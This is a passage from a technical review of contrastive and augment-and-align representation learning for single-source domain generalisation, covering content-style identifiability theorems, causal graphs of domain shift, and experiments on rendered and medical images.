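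Because $r$ is continuous, if the two members of one pair have different representations, so do the members of all sufficiently similar pairs. A single pair has probability zero, but the assumptions about the density of $z$ and the changes in style ensure that these similar pairs together have positive probability. The alignment term would then be above 0, which contradicts the previous step.

The last step is to show that the network keeps *all* the content, which the proof does using a theorem by Zimmermann and co-workers about smooth maps that turn one positive, finite density into another. With a single content factor, suppose the output rises with $c$ and then falls again, so that two different contents share one output. At the turning point the slope is zero, so many values of $c$ map to almost the same output, and the density there becomes infinite instead of uniform. A tent-shaped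 function with a sharp corner could merge contents and still give uniform outputs, but it is not smooth. So $r$ must be invertible in $c$.

Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 reuse the middle step but prevent information loss in other ways. Theorem 4.2 covers a generative model with the same content-style structure, fitted to pairs of original and altered images. Theorem 4.3 requires an invertible network with only its first $n_c$ outputs aligned. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, neither approach scales well to high-dimensional images. Theorem 4.4 is also closer to existing methods, because InfoNCE approximates alignment plus entropy as the number of negatives grows.

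### Why retained content can be unstable

In the earlier example of a colour shift, ground texture is content and coat colour is style, so every minimiser of the loss keeps ground texture and discards coat colour. A network that discarded ground texture would have a higher loss, because it would lose information that the augmentation does not change.

Adding the classification loss of augment-and-align training does not necessarily help. If the image predicts the label only through its content, a sufficiently flexible classifier can reach the lowest possible cross-entropy from any representation that holds all the content. The minimisers of Theorem 4.4 therefore also minimise the combined loss, and they all still encode the pasture. A classifier could ignore the pasture, but training on the source domain does not favour one that does.

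Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines content and style, and they urge particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging. They warn that style may be useful for a given task, but cite a result that using content alone is optimal when style may change adversarially. That result supports alignment if the change of domain affects only style, but in the colour-shift example, going from pasture to beach changes the content.

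So the theorem supports generalisation only if the augmentations alter every unstable feature the classifier might use. Ilse and colleagues say one usually cannot check this condition. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to explaining contrastive learning by invariance. The explanation does not specify which factors are nuisances, and a later task may need the ones that training discards.

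### How far the assumptions hold in practice

The proof assumes exact averages over infinitely many images and a network at the global minimum of the loss. Real training uses a finite dataset, a loss with many local minima, and an entropy estimate from a limited number of negatives. *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021) gives a finite-sample analysis for a related method, which maximises the correlation between two views. However, it assumes that the factors shared by the views are independent of the rest, which Theorem 4.4 does not require.

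Perfect alignment and the ideal output distribution may also be incompatible. LeJEPA, a recent self-supervised method, combines alignment with a term that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves, for a certain class of data-generating processes, that this method recovers the latent factors linearly if and only if they are Gaussian. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that trained representations do not reach the Gaussian target, because the target requires a vector's length to be independent of its direction and the alignment term makes the two dependent. This conflict involves a different loss from the one in Theorem 4.4, but it is a reason to check whether a method reaches the optimum its theory describes.

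The theorem assumes continuous latent factors, whereas object classes are discrete. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect the result to hold more broadly but do not prove it. They also see a problem with augmentations that act on pixels. A colour distortion can produce colour combinations that no setting of the original factors would give, so the copy is no longer an image of the form $f(c,\bar{s})$. The representation can then encode anything that stays constant within these new combinations as content, in place of the object class. Pixel operations also tend to change several factors together, which may violate the assumption about style changes.

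Nobody knows how many content factors a photograph has. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a network with too few outputs learns a lower-dimensional mixture of the content. This mixture need not favour the stable part. They also found that a network with too many outputs uses the spare ones for style. This happens because the loss rewards high entropy. In a space with more than $n_c$ dimensions, $n_c$ content factors can cover only a lower-dimensional surface, which has an entropy of minus infinity, and only style can fill the remaining dimensions.

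A larger alignment weight can counter this in practice, where the estimate of entropy stays finite. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, trained SimCLR on images of coloured shapes and measured the share of variation in each factor that a linear model could predict from the representation. At the standard weight, the share for style was 0.75 with weak augmentations and 0.38 with strong ones. Raising the weight until the alignment term was nearly zero lowered these to 0.08 and 0.04, while the share for content stayed at 1.0. A larger weight therefore removes more of the style, but it doesn't change what counts as style.

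The proof applies less directly to Barlow Twins, the alignment loss that Cho, Hwang and Lee prefer. The feature extractor built from percentiles also minimises the Barlow Twins loss, but von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the converse may not hold. For example, suppose one content factor $c_1$ is uniform between −1 and 1, $c_2$ is another content factor, and the network outputs $c_1$ and $c_1^2$. Both outputs are invariant and their correlation is zero, so the Barlow Twins loss is zero even though $c_2$ is missing. The loss only requires outputs to be uncorrelated, while maximum entropy requires them to be independent. A network trained with Barlow Twins could therefore lose content, whether the pasture or the cow, that it would have to keep under Theorem 4.4.

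### Later extensions

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the latent factors. If one view depends on factors 1 to 5 and another on factors 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, their shared content is factors 1, 2, 3 and 5. Adding two more views can reduce it to factors 1 and 2. What counts as content therefore depends on the chosen set of views, much as it depends on the augmentations in the original theorem.

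One of their theorems also removes the need to know the size of the content. Among all solutions that minimise alignment minus entropy, it selects the one that marks the most outputs as shared. The designer still has to know the total number of latent factors in each view.

Eastwood and colleagues try to keep style instead of discarding it. They give the network one output space for content and another for each type of augmentation. If the augmentations are colour changes and rotations, some pairs of augmented copies share the colour setting, some share the rotation, and some share neither. Aligning the pairs that share a colour setting in the colour space lets that space keep colour while ignoring rotation. An entropy term over all the spaces together discourages the style spaces from storing the content again.

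Their theorem guarantees recovery of the content as a block and of each style factor separately, but only if the augmented style factors are independent of the content and of one another. This independence holds if the augmentation completely replaces the original style. They consider the most realistic case to be one where style depends on content and the augmentation only partly replaces the original style. Recovery seems infeasible in that case.

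The ImageNet results were mixed. Keeping style improved average performance on 13 other tasks with the projection head's outputs, but it brought little or no benefit with the representation before the head, which performed about 20 percentage points better in any case.

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, question the strict division itself. A crop that leaves only a few pixels of a photograph may change almost every factor, so they let all factors vary, each by its own amount. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the usual similarity with a weighted distance,

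$$\sum_i \hat{\Lambda}_{ii}\,\big(H_i(x)-H_i(\bar{x})\big)^2$$

and learns the weights $\hat{\Lambda}_{ii}$ during training. A large weight marks a factor that changes little between an image and its copy. For latent factors distributed uniformly on a sphere, they prove that the minimiser recovers all of them, up to rotations and reflections among factors with equal weights.

On real photographs, recovering more information lowered class accuracy. Rusak and colleagues measured that accuracy and, as a proxy for retained style, how well a linear classifier could tell which augmentations an image had undergone. Guessing would give 50% on the augmentation test.

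| Dataset | Loss | Class accuracy | Average accuracy on augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

They attribute the trade-off mainly to the augmentations, whose combined effects do not fit the distribution the theorem assumes. The loss of nine percentage points on ImageNet also makes it hard to recommend keeping style as a general safeguard for classification.

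Even when the information survives, it may be distorted in a way that makes it hard for a simple classifier to use. Zaliaduonis and colleagues study InfoNCE with latent factors on a sphere, where every pair shares one part, $u$, and differs in another, $v$. They prove that a map which slightly shrinks $v$ has a lower loss than any map that preserves distances. This is compatible with Theorem 4.4, which guarantees recovery of content only up to an invertible function, and that function may distort it.

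In the simplest simulation, a linear model recovered all the variation in the latent factors when every factor could change between copies, but only 6% when one factor stayed fixed. An encoder designed to invert the data-generating process raised this to 99%. When augmentations are limited, what a network learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as its loss.

Smith addresses the mixing of factors within the content block. In this method, content factors fluctuate around a stable average for each image, and the designer gives each image its own augmentation strengths and records them. If a shape's horizontal and vertical positions respond differently to those strengths, a representation that stores their sum and difference shows correlations that reveal the mixing. Smith proves that, in a Gaussian model, the individual factors can be identified if their responses are distinct.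 On simple images of shapes, varying the strengths moderately raised the average correlation between learned outputs and true factors from 0.84 to 0.93, but stronger variation lowered it to 0.58. *DSReg* (2026) also aims to recover individual factors. It starts from the LeJEPA result, which leaves them mixed by a rotation.

Separating the factors would help domain generalisation, because a designer could later remove the pasture and keep the cow. However, Smith's augmentations target factors known in advance, and the experiments include no natural photographs. A designer who could vary the ground texture on its own could already make it count as style under Theorem 4.4. Even with separate factors, the designer would have to know that pasture is the unstable one.

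Several theorems avoid this choice by defining content as what different domains share, rather than what augmentations leave unchanged. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) separates content from style without matched image pairs or knowledge of how many content and style factors there are. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) drops the requirement that the latent factors be statistically independent. It still assumes that the distribution of style varies enough between domains to tell them apart, and with only one source domain there is no such variation.

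## A causal model that separates the two invariances

The causal model behind Theorem 4.4 of von Kügelgen and colleagues has no variable for the domain. Cho and Lee added one, which makes it possible to analyse whether the factors that augmentation leaves unchanged also stay the same when the domain changes.

### The graph, arrow by arrow

An image $X$ and its label $Y$ both depend on hidden properties of the scene, such as the animal and its surroundings. Cho and Lee call these properties $W$ and draw $X \leftarrow W \rightarrow Y$. A classifier can predict $Y$ from $X$ because the two are correlated through their common causes, although no arrow connects them directly.

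A choice of augmentations divides $W$ into content $C$ and style $S$, and the full graph has these arrows:

- $C \to X$ and $S \to X$: content and style together produce the image.
- $C \to Y$: content causes the label. Style has no arrow to the label, so an edit that changes only style leaves the label correct.
- $C \to S$: content influences style, as breed influences coat colour. Style can therefore predict the label without causing it.
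- $C \to \bar{X}$ and $\bar{S} \to \bar{X}$: the augmentation is a soft intervention that replaces $S$ with $\bar{S}$, and the altered copy $\bar{X}$ arises from the old content and the new style.
- $D \to C$ and $D \to S$: the domain $D$ may affect both.

The arrow from $D$ to $C$ causes the trouble. If colour shifts are the only augmentation, the city street behind a cow counts as content, and moving from Ireland to India changes how often such streets appear.

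In single-source training, all the images come from $P(C,S,Y \mid D=\text{photograph})$. Because $D$ has only one value, it cannot correlate with any other variable. Testing whether the domain affects ground texture would require comparing this distribution with the one for another value of $D$. Augmented copies cannot replace data from a second domain, because the designer chose how $\bar{S}$ varies, and this choice need not resemble any effect of $D$.

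Cho and Lee stress that the augmentation defines content and style, and the domain plays no part in the definition.

### Four kinds of factor

Each latent factor therefore has two separate properties: whether the augmentations change it, and whether its relation to the label changes with the domain. The examples in this table assume that the only augmentation is a colour shift.

| | Same relation to the label in every domain | Relation to the label changes with the domain |
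|---|---|---|
| **Content** (unchanged by the augmentation) | Outline of the animal: training keeps it, and it still works in the target | Texture of the ground: training keeps it, and it misleads in the target |
| **Style** (changed by the augmentation) | Coat colour that is typical of a breed everywhere: training discards useful evidence | Colour cast of one camera: training discards a misleading cue |

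The alignment loss depends only on a factor's row, whereas accuracy in the target domain depends on its column. Alignment helps to the extent that the factors lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Ground texture, at the top right, is an example of the failure that Cho and Lee describe. Stronger augmentation can move it down into the row that training discards, but the same edits may also cause training to discard some of the outline.

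The bottom left cell is easy to overlook because an augmentation can belong there and still leave every label correct. Rotating a picture of a horse doesn't change its label, for example, yet Ilse and colleagues found that random rotations alone drastically lowered accuracy on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their explanation is that animals and people are usually upright, and a network trained without rotations can use this regularity. They argue that it isn't enough to call for a "label-preserving transformation", the usual phrase, and that one has to ask which causes of the image an augmentation changes.

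### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, equally common in photographs and in sketches. Each image has a shape and a texture, each of which indicates one of the classes. Shape indicates the correct class 90% of the time in both domains, while texture does so 95% of the time in photographs and 50% of the time in sketches. Given the label, shape and texture are independent. The only augmentation is a colour change, which leaves both features intact.

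| Shape | Texture | Share of photographs | Share of sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 45% |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | 45% |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | 5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

The choice between shape and texture matters only when they point to different classes. This happens in 14% of photographs, and texture is right in about 68% of those (9.5 out of 14). The best classifier for photographs therefore follows texture in every conflict and gets 85.5 + 9.5 = 95% right. In sketches the two features conflict half the time and texture is right in only a tenth of the conflicts, so the same classifier gets 45 + 5 = 50% right. A classifier that used shape alone would get 90% right in both domains.

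Augment-and-align training has no reason to prefer shape, as its two losses show:

| Representation | Alignment loss | Best cross-entropy on photographs | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 0 | 0.119 | 95% | 50% |
| Texture only | 0 | 0.199 | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 0 | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |

All three representations are perfectly augmentation-invariant if alignment is measured as the squared distance between an image and its copy. The cross-entropy differs between them, but it is worst for the representation that generalises.

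Suppose the designer adds an edit that gives each object a random texture, which matches the correct class half the time. If a share $q$ of the training images is edited, texture indicates the correct class in $0.95 - 0.45q$ of them. Once $q$ exceeds one ninth, this falls below the 0.9 for shape, and the best classifier follows shape. The calculation assumes that the network cannot distinguish edited images from originals. If it can, it may still use texture in the originals and ignore it in the edited images. Exact alignment prevents this because texture differs between an image and its edited copy, so a representation that is identical for both cannot encode it.

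The better augmentation lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95% to 90%. Anyone who chose augmentations by accuracy on held-out photographs would reject it.

### When an augmentation can replace a change of domain

Ilse and colleagues state a condition under which editing an image amounts to changing the world that produced it. They sort features by cause: $h_d$ are the features that the domain causes, such as the colours of a landscape, and $h_y$ are those that the label causes, such as the shape of an animal. A function $f$ turns both into an image, $x = f(h_d, h_y)$. An augmentation can stand in for an intervention on the landscape itself if

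$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big) = f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\,h_y\big)$$

The left side corresponds to photographing the scene and then editing the picture, and the right side to changing the scene before photographing it. Here $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ denotes a random intervention on $h_d$. Ilse and colleagues call the condition *intervention-augmentation equivariance*. It requires every edit to give the same picture as photographing the scene after some change to $h_d$ alone.

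Hue is a simple case, because it can be written as an angle on a colour circle. An edit that adds 90° turns a hue of 40° into 130°. If hue is one of the features that the domain determines, photographing the same scene with a hue of 130° would have produced the same picture. Image rotations and swaps of the three colour channels work similarly. Ilse and colleagues describe all of these as actions of a mathematical group, whose elements can be applied either to the picture or to the features behind it. The condition then follows if $f$ is equivariant to these actions and they do not change $h_y$.

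How much a designer has to know becomes clearer when $f$ is linear. Let $x = A h_d + B h_y$, with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, and let the edit add $A\xi$ for some random vector $\xi$. Then

$$x + A\xi = A(h_d+\xi) + B h_y$$

and the condition holds. Noise that lies in the directions of $B$ would alter $h_y$ instead. To tell the two apart, the designer must know $A$, that is, how the domain's features show up in the pixels. With real photographs even a reasonable edit can miss. Darkening every pixel makes a street scene dimmer, but nightfall also switches on the headlights.

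The equation limits which features an augmentation may change but does not require it to change all of them. An augmentation that changes nothing satisfies it, as does the colour change in the worked example, where texture still misleads the classifier. Ilse and colleagues therefore also assume that the augmentations vary all of $h_d$. If both conditions hold, style coincides with the features that the domain causes and content with those that the label causes, and the two off-diagonal cells of the table are empty.

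Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, turn this pair of conditions into a theorem. They write $Z$ for the *spurious factors*, which affect the image and correlate with the label without causing it, and $X(z)$ for the image that would have resulted had $Z$ been $z$. A transformation $t$ is label-preserving in their strict sense if every image $X(z)$ has some $z'$ with

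$$t(X(z)) = X(z')$$

For a tilted camera, a rotation by 30° gives $X(z+30)$. In bird classification, a colour change may fail the test because it can turn one species into another.

Suppose that all the transformations pass this test and that together they produce every possible value of $Z$. Training on the source data while enforcing $H(x)=H(t(x))$ exactly, which is augment-and-align with an alignment loss of zero, then gives the predictor with the lowest source error among those unaffected by changes in $Z$. Adding the transformed images to the training set without alignment gives the same guarantee only if no part of the image depends on $Z$ and the label in combination. The theorem thus supports alignment over plain augmentation, provided the transformations meet its conditions. Wang and Veitch do not expect this in practice, because hand-made transformations rarely cover every value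 of $Z$. They also cite evidence that deep networks can memorise the transformations used in training and then fail on new ones.

### Does the label cause the features?

In Cho and Lee's graph, content causes the label, whereas in Ilse and colleagues' graph, the label causes $h_y$, and this difference in direction is more important than it may appear.

Cho and Lee draw no arrow from $D$ to $Y$, and $C$ is the label's only cause. It follows that

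$$P(Y \mid C, D) = P(Y \mid C)$$

The domain may change which contents are common, but the relation between the complete content and the label stays the same. Read strictly, the graph therefore implies that a representation holding all the content is domain-invariant, even with an arrow from $D$ to $C$. A network can still fail if the target contains combinations that the source did not. If every cow in the source images stands on pasture and every camel on sand, the data do not determine the label for a cow on sand, and the network may have learned to use either the animal or the background.

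This graph cannot produce the worked example, because the relation between content and label changes between photographs and sketches. When shape and texture conflict, texture indicates the correct class 68% of the time in photographs and 10% in sketches. The example requires a graph in which the label causes both shape and texture, and each is an imperfect indicator of the label.

Ilse and colleagues' graph has that direction but has a different gap, since it does not explain why texture should predict the class within photographs alone. The only path connecting $h_d$ to the label runs through the domain and a hidden confounder $c$ ($h_d \leftarrow d \leftarrow c \rightarrow y$). When $d$ has a single value, this path is blocked and $h_d$ no longer predicts the label. This is not a problem in their setting, where the learner pools several domains. In their cow example, each landscape is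 a domain.

Wang and Veitch's model can explain this. It assumes that the label and the spurious factors share a hidden cause $U$, which varies within each domain and can be distributed differently in different domains. Their main example is a system that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its performance varied considerably across 11 clinics in Thailand that used it. Possible reasons included the lighting in the room, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. If staff at one clinic tended to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, brightness would predict disease there, but not necessarily at another clinic. Texture in the worked example can be related to the label in the same way.

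Only three families of causal graph fit Wang and Veitch's assumptions. For each one, they derive what stays the same across domains if a representation ignores the spurious factors.

| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same across domains |
|---|---|---|
| *Anti-causal*: the label causes the image | Disease and a photograph of the retina | Distribution of the representation within each class |
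| *Confounded outcome*: features cause the label, which shares a hidden cause with the spurious factors | Whether readers find a review helpful, where cheerful people write and rate differently | Distribution of the representation over all examples |
| *Confounded descendant*: the inputs include causes and effects of the label | Disease and a set of medical tests, with patients' demographics as a spurious factor | Probability of the label given the representation |

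Much of the disagreement over what "domain-invariant" means comes from these differences. A condition on $P(Y \mid H(X))$ suits the confounded-descendant structure. In the worked example, which is anti-causal, shape satisfies this condition only because the classes are equally common in both domains. If one class made up 90% of sketches, shape would be as reliable as before within each class, but a sketch whose shape indicated the common class would belong to it 98.8% of the time, and a sketch whose shape indicated the other class would belong to that one 50% of the time. In photographs, both figures would be 90%.

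This does limited harm in anti-causal problems. Wang and Veitch show that the error in a new domain equals the source error with each class reweighted by $P_T(Y)/P_S(Y)$, so a predictor built on an invariant representation stays nearly optimal if the class frequencies change little. They can guarantee nothing for the confounded-outcome structure without further assumptions, even when the representation ignores every spurious factor.

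They also warn that enforcing the wrong condition can make a representation depend *more* on the spurious factors. A single-source learner does not run this risk, but it also gains nothing from the conditions. With one domain, every representation satisfies all three, because there is no second domain in which it could behave differently. The remaining option is augmentation, which in their theorem works under any of the three structures.

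A dataset's causal structure is not always clear. An animal's species exists before anyone takes its picture, so the species causes the image, and Ilse and colleagues believe that most domain generalisation problems are like this. A label that an annotator adds after looking at the picture fits Cho and Lee's arrow better. Researchers disagree even about Coloured MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with the labels. Ilse and colleagues say the digit directly causes the label, while Wang and Veitch classify the dataset as anti-causal.

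### Why one domain cannot settle the matter

The worked example can be reversed to give a second world, where texture is right 95% of the time everywhere, while shape is right 90% of the time in photographs and 50% in sketches. Photographs have the same distribution in both worlds, so a training method that uses only photographs must behave the same way in both, and adding more photographs cannot distinguish the two worlds. If the method learns to follow texture, it gets 50% of sketches right in the original world and 95% in the reversed one. If it learns to follow shape, it gets 90% and 50%.

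Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version. Their learner is slightly better off, since its data come from several domains, but nobody has recorded which example belongs to which. In their example two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, predict a binary label. $X_1$ matches the label in 75% of the pooled data and $X_2$ in 85%. Two different processes produce exactly this dataset:

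- $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time in both domains, and $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- $X_2$ matches the label 85% of the time in both domains, and $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Their theorem extends this beyond two features. For any such pooled distribution, one can construct another process that generates the same data but in which a feature that was spurious in the original counts as invariant.

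They also built both cases out of images. In Coloured MNIST, the digit's shape is the stable feature and its colour is spurious, while a variant they call MCOLOR reverses these roles. In both test domains, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the domains? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
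| EIIL, which infers domains from a plainly trained model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well on Coloured MNIST but not on MCOLOR, because it assumes that whatever a model learns first in plain training is spurious, which is false on MCOLOR. Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al.) does well on both because it is given each image's domain label.

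Additional domains narrow down which sets of features could be invariant. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports simulations with two features and 200 samples per domain. In one simulation, data from two domains left either the first feature alone or both features together as possible answers, and a third domain ruled out the pair. In another, the third domain left only the pair. With a single domain, either feature alone or the pair would pass as invariant.

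A learner could try to generate the missing domains itself. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies this idea for data such as molecules, in which atoms are linked into a network. Some methods guess which part of each molecule determines the label, then combine that part with the remainder of another molecule and keep the first molecule's label. In the paper's example, the stable part disagrees with the label 25% of the time, and the unstable part disagrees 10% of the time in one domain and 20% in the other. If a method mistakes the unstable part for the stable one, the stable part disagrees with the label in 50% of the generated examples and the unstable part in only 15%. The stable part is then useless for predicting the label, even though the generated domains were supposed to expose its relation to the label.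 The same mistake is possible when an image generator uses the network being trained to check its labels.

The same paper defines a minimum requirement called *variation sufficiency*. Every unstable feature's relation to the label must differ between at least two training domains. A single domain cannot meet this requirement, whatever the training method.

Lin and colleagues partly solve this problem by using other information about each example, such as the time or place of a recording. They prove that this works under two conditions. No split of the data by the extra information may change how the stable features relate to the label, and for every spurious feature, at least one split must change that relation. One test was to detect smiling in photographs after training on data where smiling correlated with gender. Plain training scored 47.6% in the worst test case. Their method reached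 67.3% with seven annotations, such as age and glasses, but not gender. Invariant risk minimisation reached 75.0% with gender labels. With only one annotation, their method did no better than plain training.

So a dataset treated as one domain may contain usable variation if it includes dates and locations. Dividing the examples by label would not work, because Lin and colleagues prove that doing so violates the first condition.

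### What a well-chosen augmentation adds

These impossibility results apply to learners that have only images and labels. A designer who chooses an augmentation also assumes that it imitates something that could change between domains and does not alter the stable features. If that assumption is true, one source domain may be enough.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) defend this position for medical scans in *Generalizable Single-Source Cross-modality Medical Image Segmentation via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*. The task is to mark which pixels belong to which organ or bone, training on one type of scan, such as CT, and testing on another, such as MRI. In their causal model, as in Cho and Lee's, content causes both the style and the correct marking. However, they assume that domains differ only through interventions on style, which removes the arrow from $D$ to $C$. The assumption is plausible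 here because a patient's vertebrae keep their shape from one scanner to another.

A diffusion model, an image generator that follows text prompts, varies the style. A prompt such as "MRI" sets the appearance. An added network, ControlNet, makes the generator place the anatomy where the expert marked it in the source image. Training combines a segmentation loss with InfoNCE, which is applied to patches of each original image and its generated counterpart.

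Training used CT scans of the lower spine, and testing used MRI scans. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true markings, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match.

| Training | Dice score on MRI |
|---|---|
| CT, basic augmentations | 0.05 |
| CT, basic augmentations with alignment | 0.43 |
| CT, random nonlinear intensity changes with alignment | 73.23 |
| CT, generated images without alignment | 67.47 |
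| CT, generated images with alignment | 74.93 |
| MRI itself | 87.43 |

Alignment added almost nothing with basic augmentations, such as changes in brightness and geometry, but about 7.5 points with the generated images. Most of the improvement still came from the images themselves. These results are expected if alignment can only remove what the augmentations vary.

A further test varied how completely the generator changed the style. When Chen and colleagues trained ControlNet directly, it learned the appearance of CT along with the anatomy. The generated "MRI" images still resembled CT scans, and the Dice score fell from 74.93 to 44.83. To avoid this, they first fine-tuned a copy of the generator on CT, trained ControlNet with that copy, and then attached ControlNet to the original generator.

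The method succeeded with a good deal more information than one labelled source domain provides. Its generator had already been trained on a large collection of medical images of several types, and the prompts named the type of scan used in the test. However, random intensity changes came within two points of the full method on this task without any such prompt. They also rely on the assumption that scanners alter intensities but not anatomy, and this assumption seems to explain much of the success.

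The separation was still imperfect. ControlNet reproduced large structures such as the vertebral bodies well, but was less accurate on small ones such as the arch at the back of each vertebra. In those places the augmentation changed the image's content, but training still used the expert's original marking as the label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may have reduced accuracy.

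In the spine study, experts drew the content by hand in every training image. Cho and Lee's graph can represent such knowledge but does not supply it, since swapping the words "shape" and "texture" throughout the worked example would leave every arrow unchanged. For photographs and sketches, a designer has to decide which properties of a horse survive in a drawing, and marking an outline on a photograph does not settle that. Cho and colleagues observe that newer methods address this with increasingly complex augmentations, and that it is still unclear whether any of these guarantees generalisation to an unseen domain.

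## Experiments in which the changing factors are known

Nobody can list everything that differs between photographs and sketches, so when a network trained on photographs fails on sketches, there are usually several possible explanations. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating data from known factors or altering real images in known ways. They can then check which factors the network's representation retains, and how well the network performs under changes that its training did or did not include.

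### A simulation with ten known factors

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested Theorem 4.4 on artificial data with five content factors and five style factors. A fixed random network turned the ten factors into an observation, and the augmentation added noise to each style factor with a set probability. They used InfoNCE to train an encoder with five outputs, then fitted a flexible regression to predict the true factors from those outputs. The regression's score, $R^2$, is the share of a factor's variation that it predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the factor's average.

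| Chance that a style factor changes | Dependence between factors | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | Within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | The same, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder kept nearly all the content in every setting. Only part of the rise in the style score is a failure.

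In the third row, the content factors are correlated with each other, so they effectively take up fewer than five dimensions. An encoder with three outputs already recovered almost all the content, and the one with five used its spare capacity to store some of the style. Style is independent of content in this row, so it could not have been predicted from content alone. A perfect minimiser of the loss would not store any style, so the 0.37 reflects a gap between the theorem and real training.

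In the fourth row, style is a linear function of content plus noise. With the simulation's settings, content contributes on average about 25 parts of a style factor's variance and noise about 5, so content alone could predict roughly 83% of the variation in style. The measured 0.80 is about what a representation that stored content but no style would give.

This dependence matters to anyone who inspects a network for unwanted features. Suppose a regression can predict green pasture from a network's representations of cow photographs. The representations may encode the pasture, or they may encode only the cow, from which the regression infers the pasture. Two networks that differ in this way could get the same score on source images but behave differently on photographs of cows on a beach. To tell them apart, one has to change the background while keeping the animal the same, and see whether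 the representation changes. The simulation has no labels and no second domain, so it tests what information alignment keeps, but not whether a classifier could use that information in another domain.

### Rendered objects and shortcuts

The same researchers built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images of seven objects: a teapot, a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head. Ten further factors describe each scene, including the object's position, rotation and hue, the hue of the ground, and the position and hue of a spotlight. Some factors depend on others. For example, hares tend to match the colours of their surroundings, as some real hares do.

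The researchers made training pairs either by editing the finished picture, as ordinary augmentation does, or by changing the underlying factors and rendering the scene again, as the theorem assumes. They trained an encoder with eight outputs on each kind of pair, without labels, and fitted a simple classifier to predict the object class. In the table, the class column gives accuracy and the other columns give $R^2$.

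| Change between the two images | Class | Object position | Object hue | Ground hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

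Chance accuracy for class is 0.14. None of these changes turns one object into another, so class should count as content in every row, and the theorem predicts that the encoder keeps it. The encoder kept class for the re-rendered pairs but not for any single edit.

The likely reason is a *shortcut*, a feature that lets the encoder solve the training task without learning the property the designer cares about. InfoNCE only requires the encoder to pick out each image's copy from the batch. Crops preserve the ground's hue, which provides much of the information needed to identify the right copy. With small crops, the encoder kept the ground's hue perfectly and lost every other factor, including class. Colour distortion removes that shortcut but preserves the object's position, which crops disturb. The encoder learned to recognise the object reliably only when both edits were present.

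With small crops and colour distortion, the regression still predicted the spotlight's position with an $R^2$ of 0.93, although the position is independent of class. This result doesn't quite support von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that the combination isolates class as the only content.

Rotating the whole picture both turns and moves the object. Class accuracy was 0.33 with these rotations and 1.00 when the researchers rotated the object itself before rendering.

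Part of the loss of class information happens in the encoder's last layer. One layer earlier, class accuracy was 0.71 with colour distortion and 0.43 with large crops. Barlow Twins gave a similar pattern to InfoNCE. Its class accuracy was 0.48 with colour distortion, 0.17 with large crops, 0.87 with both, and 1.00 with re-rendered hues.

The researchers also used real photographs of objects that a robotic arm moves. Colour distortion again removed colour, with an $R^2$ of 0.09 for background colour, against 1.00 with large crops. These photographs could not confirm the result for shape, because even a network trained with labels on the unaltered images reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25 for shape.

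The encoders in these tests were trained without labels. Augment-and-align training uses labels, so its classification loss would penalise an encoder that discarded class information in this way, but not one that relied on a shortcut that also predicts the label in the source domain.

### Choosing an augmentation with a domain classifier

Because edits have such side effects, it would help to measure how well an augmentation removes the differences between domains. Ilse and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, Select Data Augmentation (SDA), which relies on a network that predicts an image's domain instead of its class:

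1. Divide the images from all training domains into a training set and a validation set.
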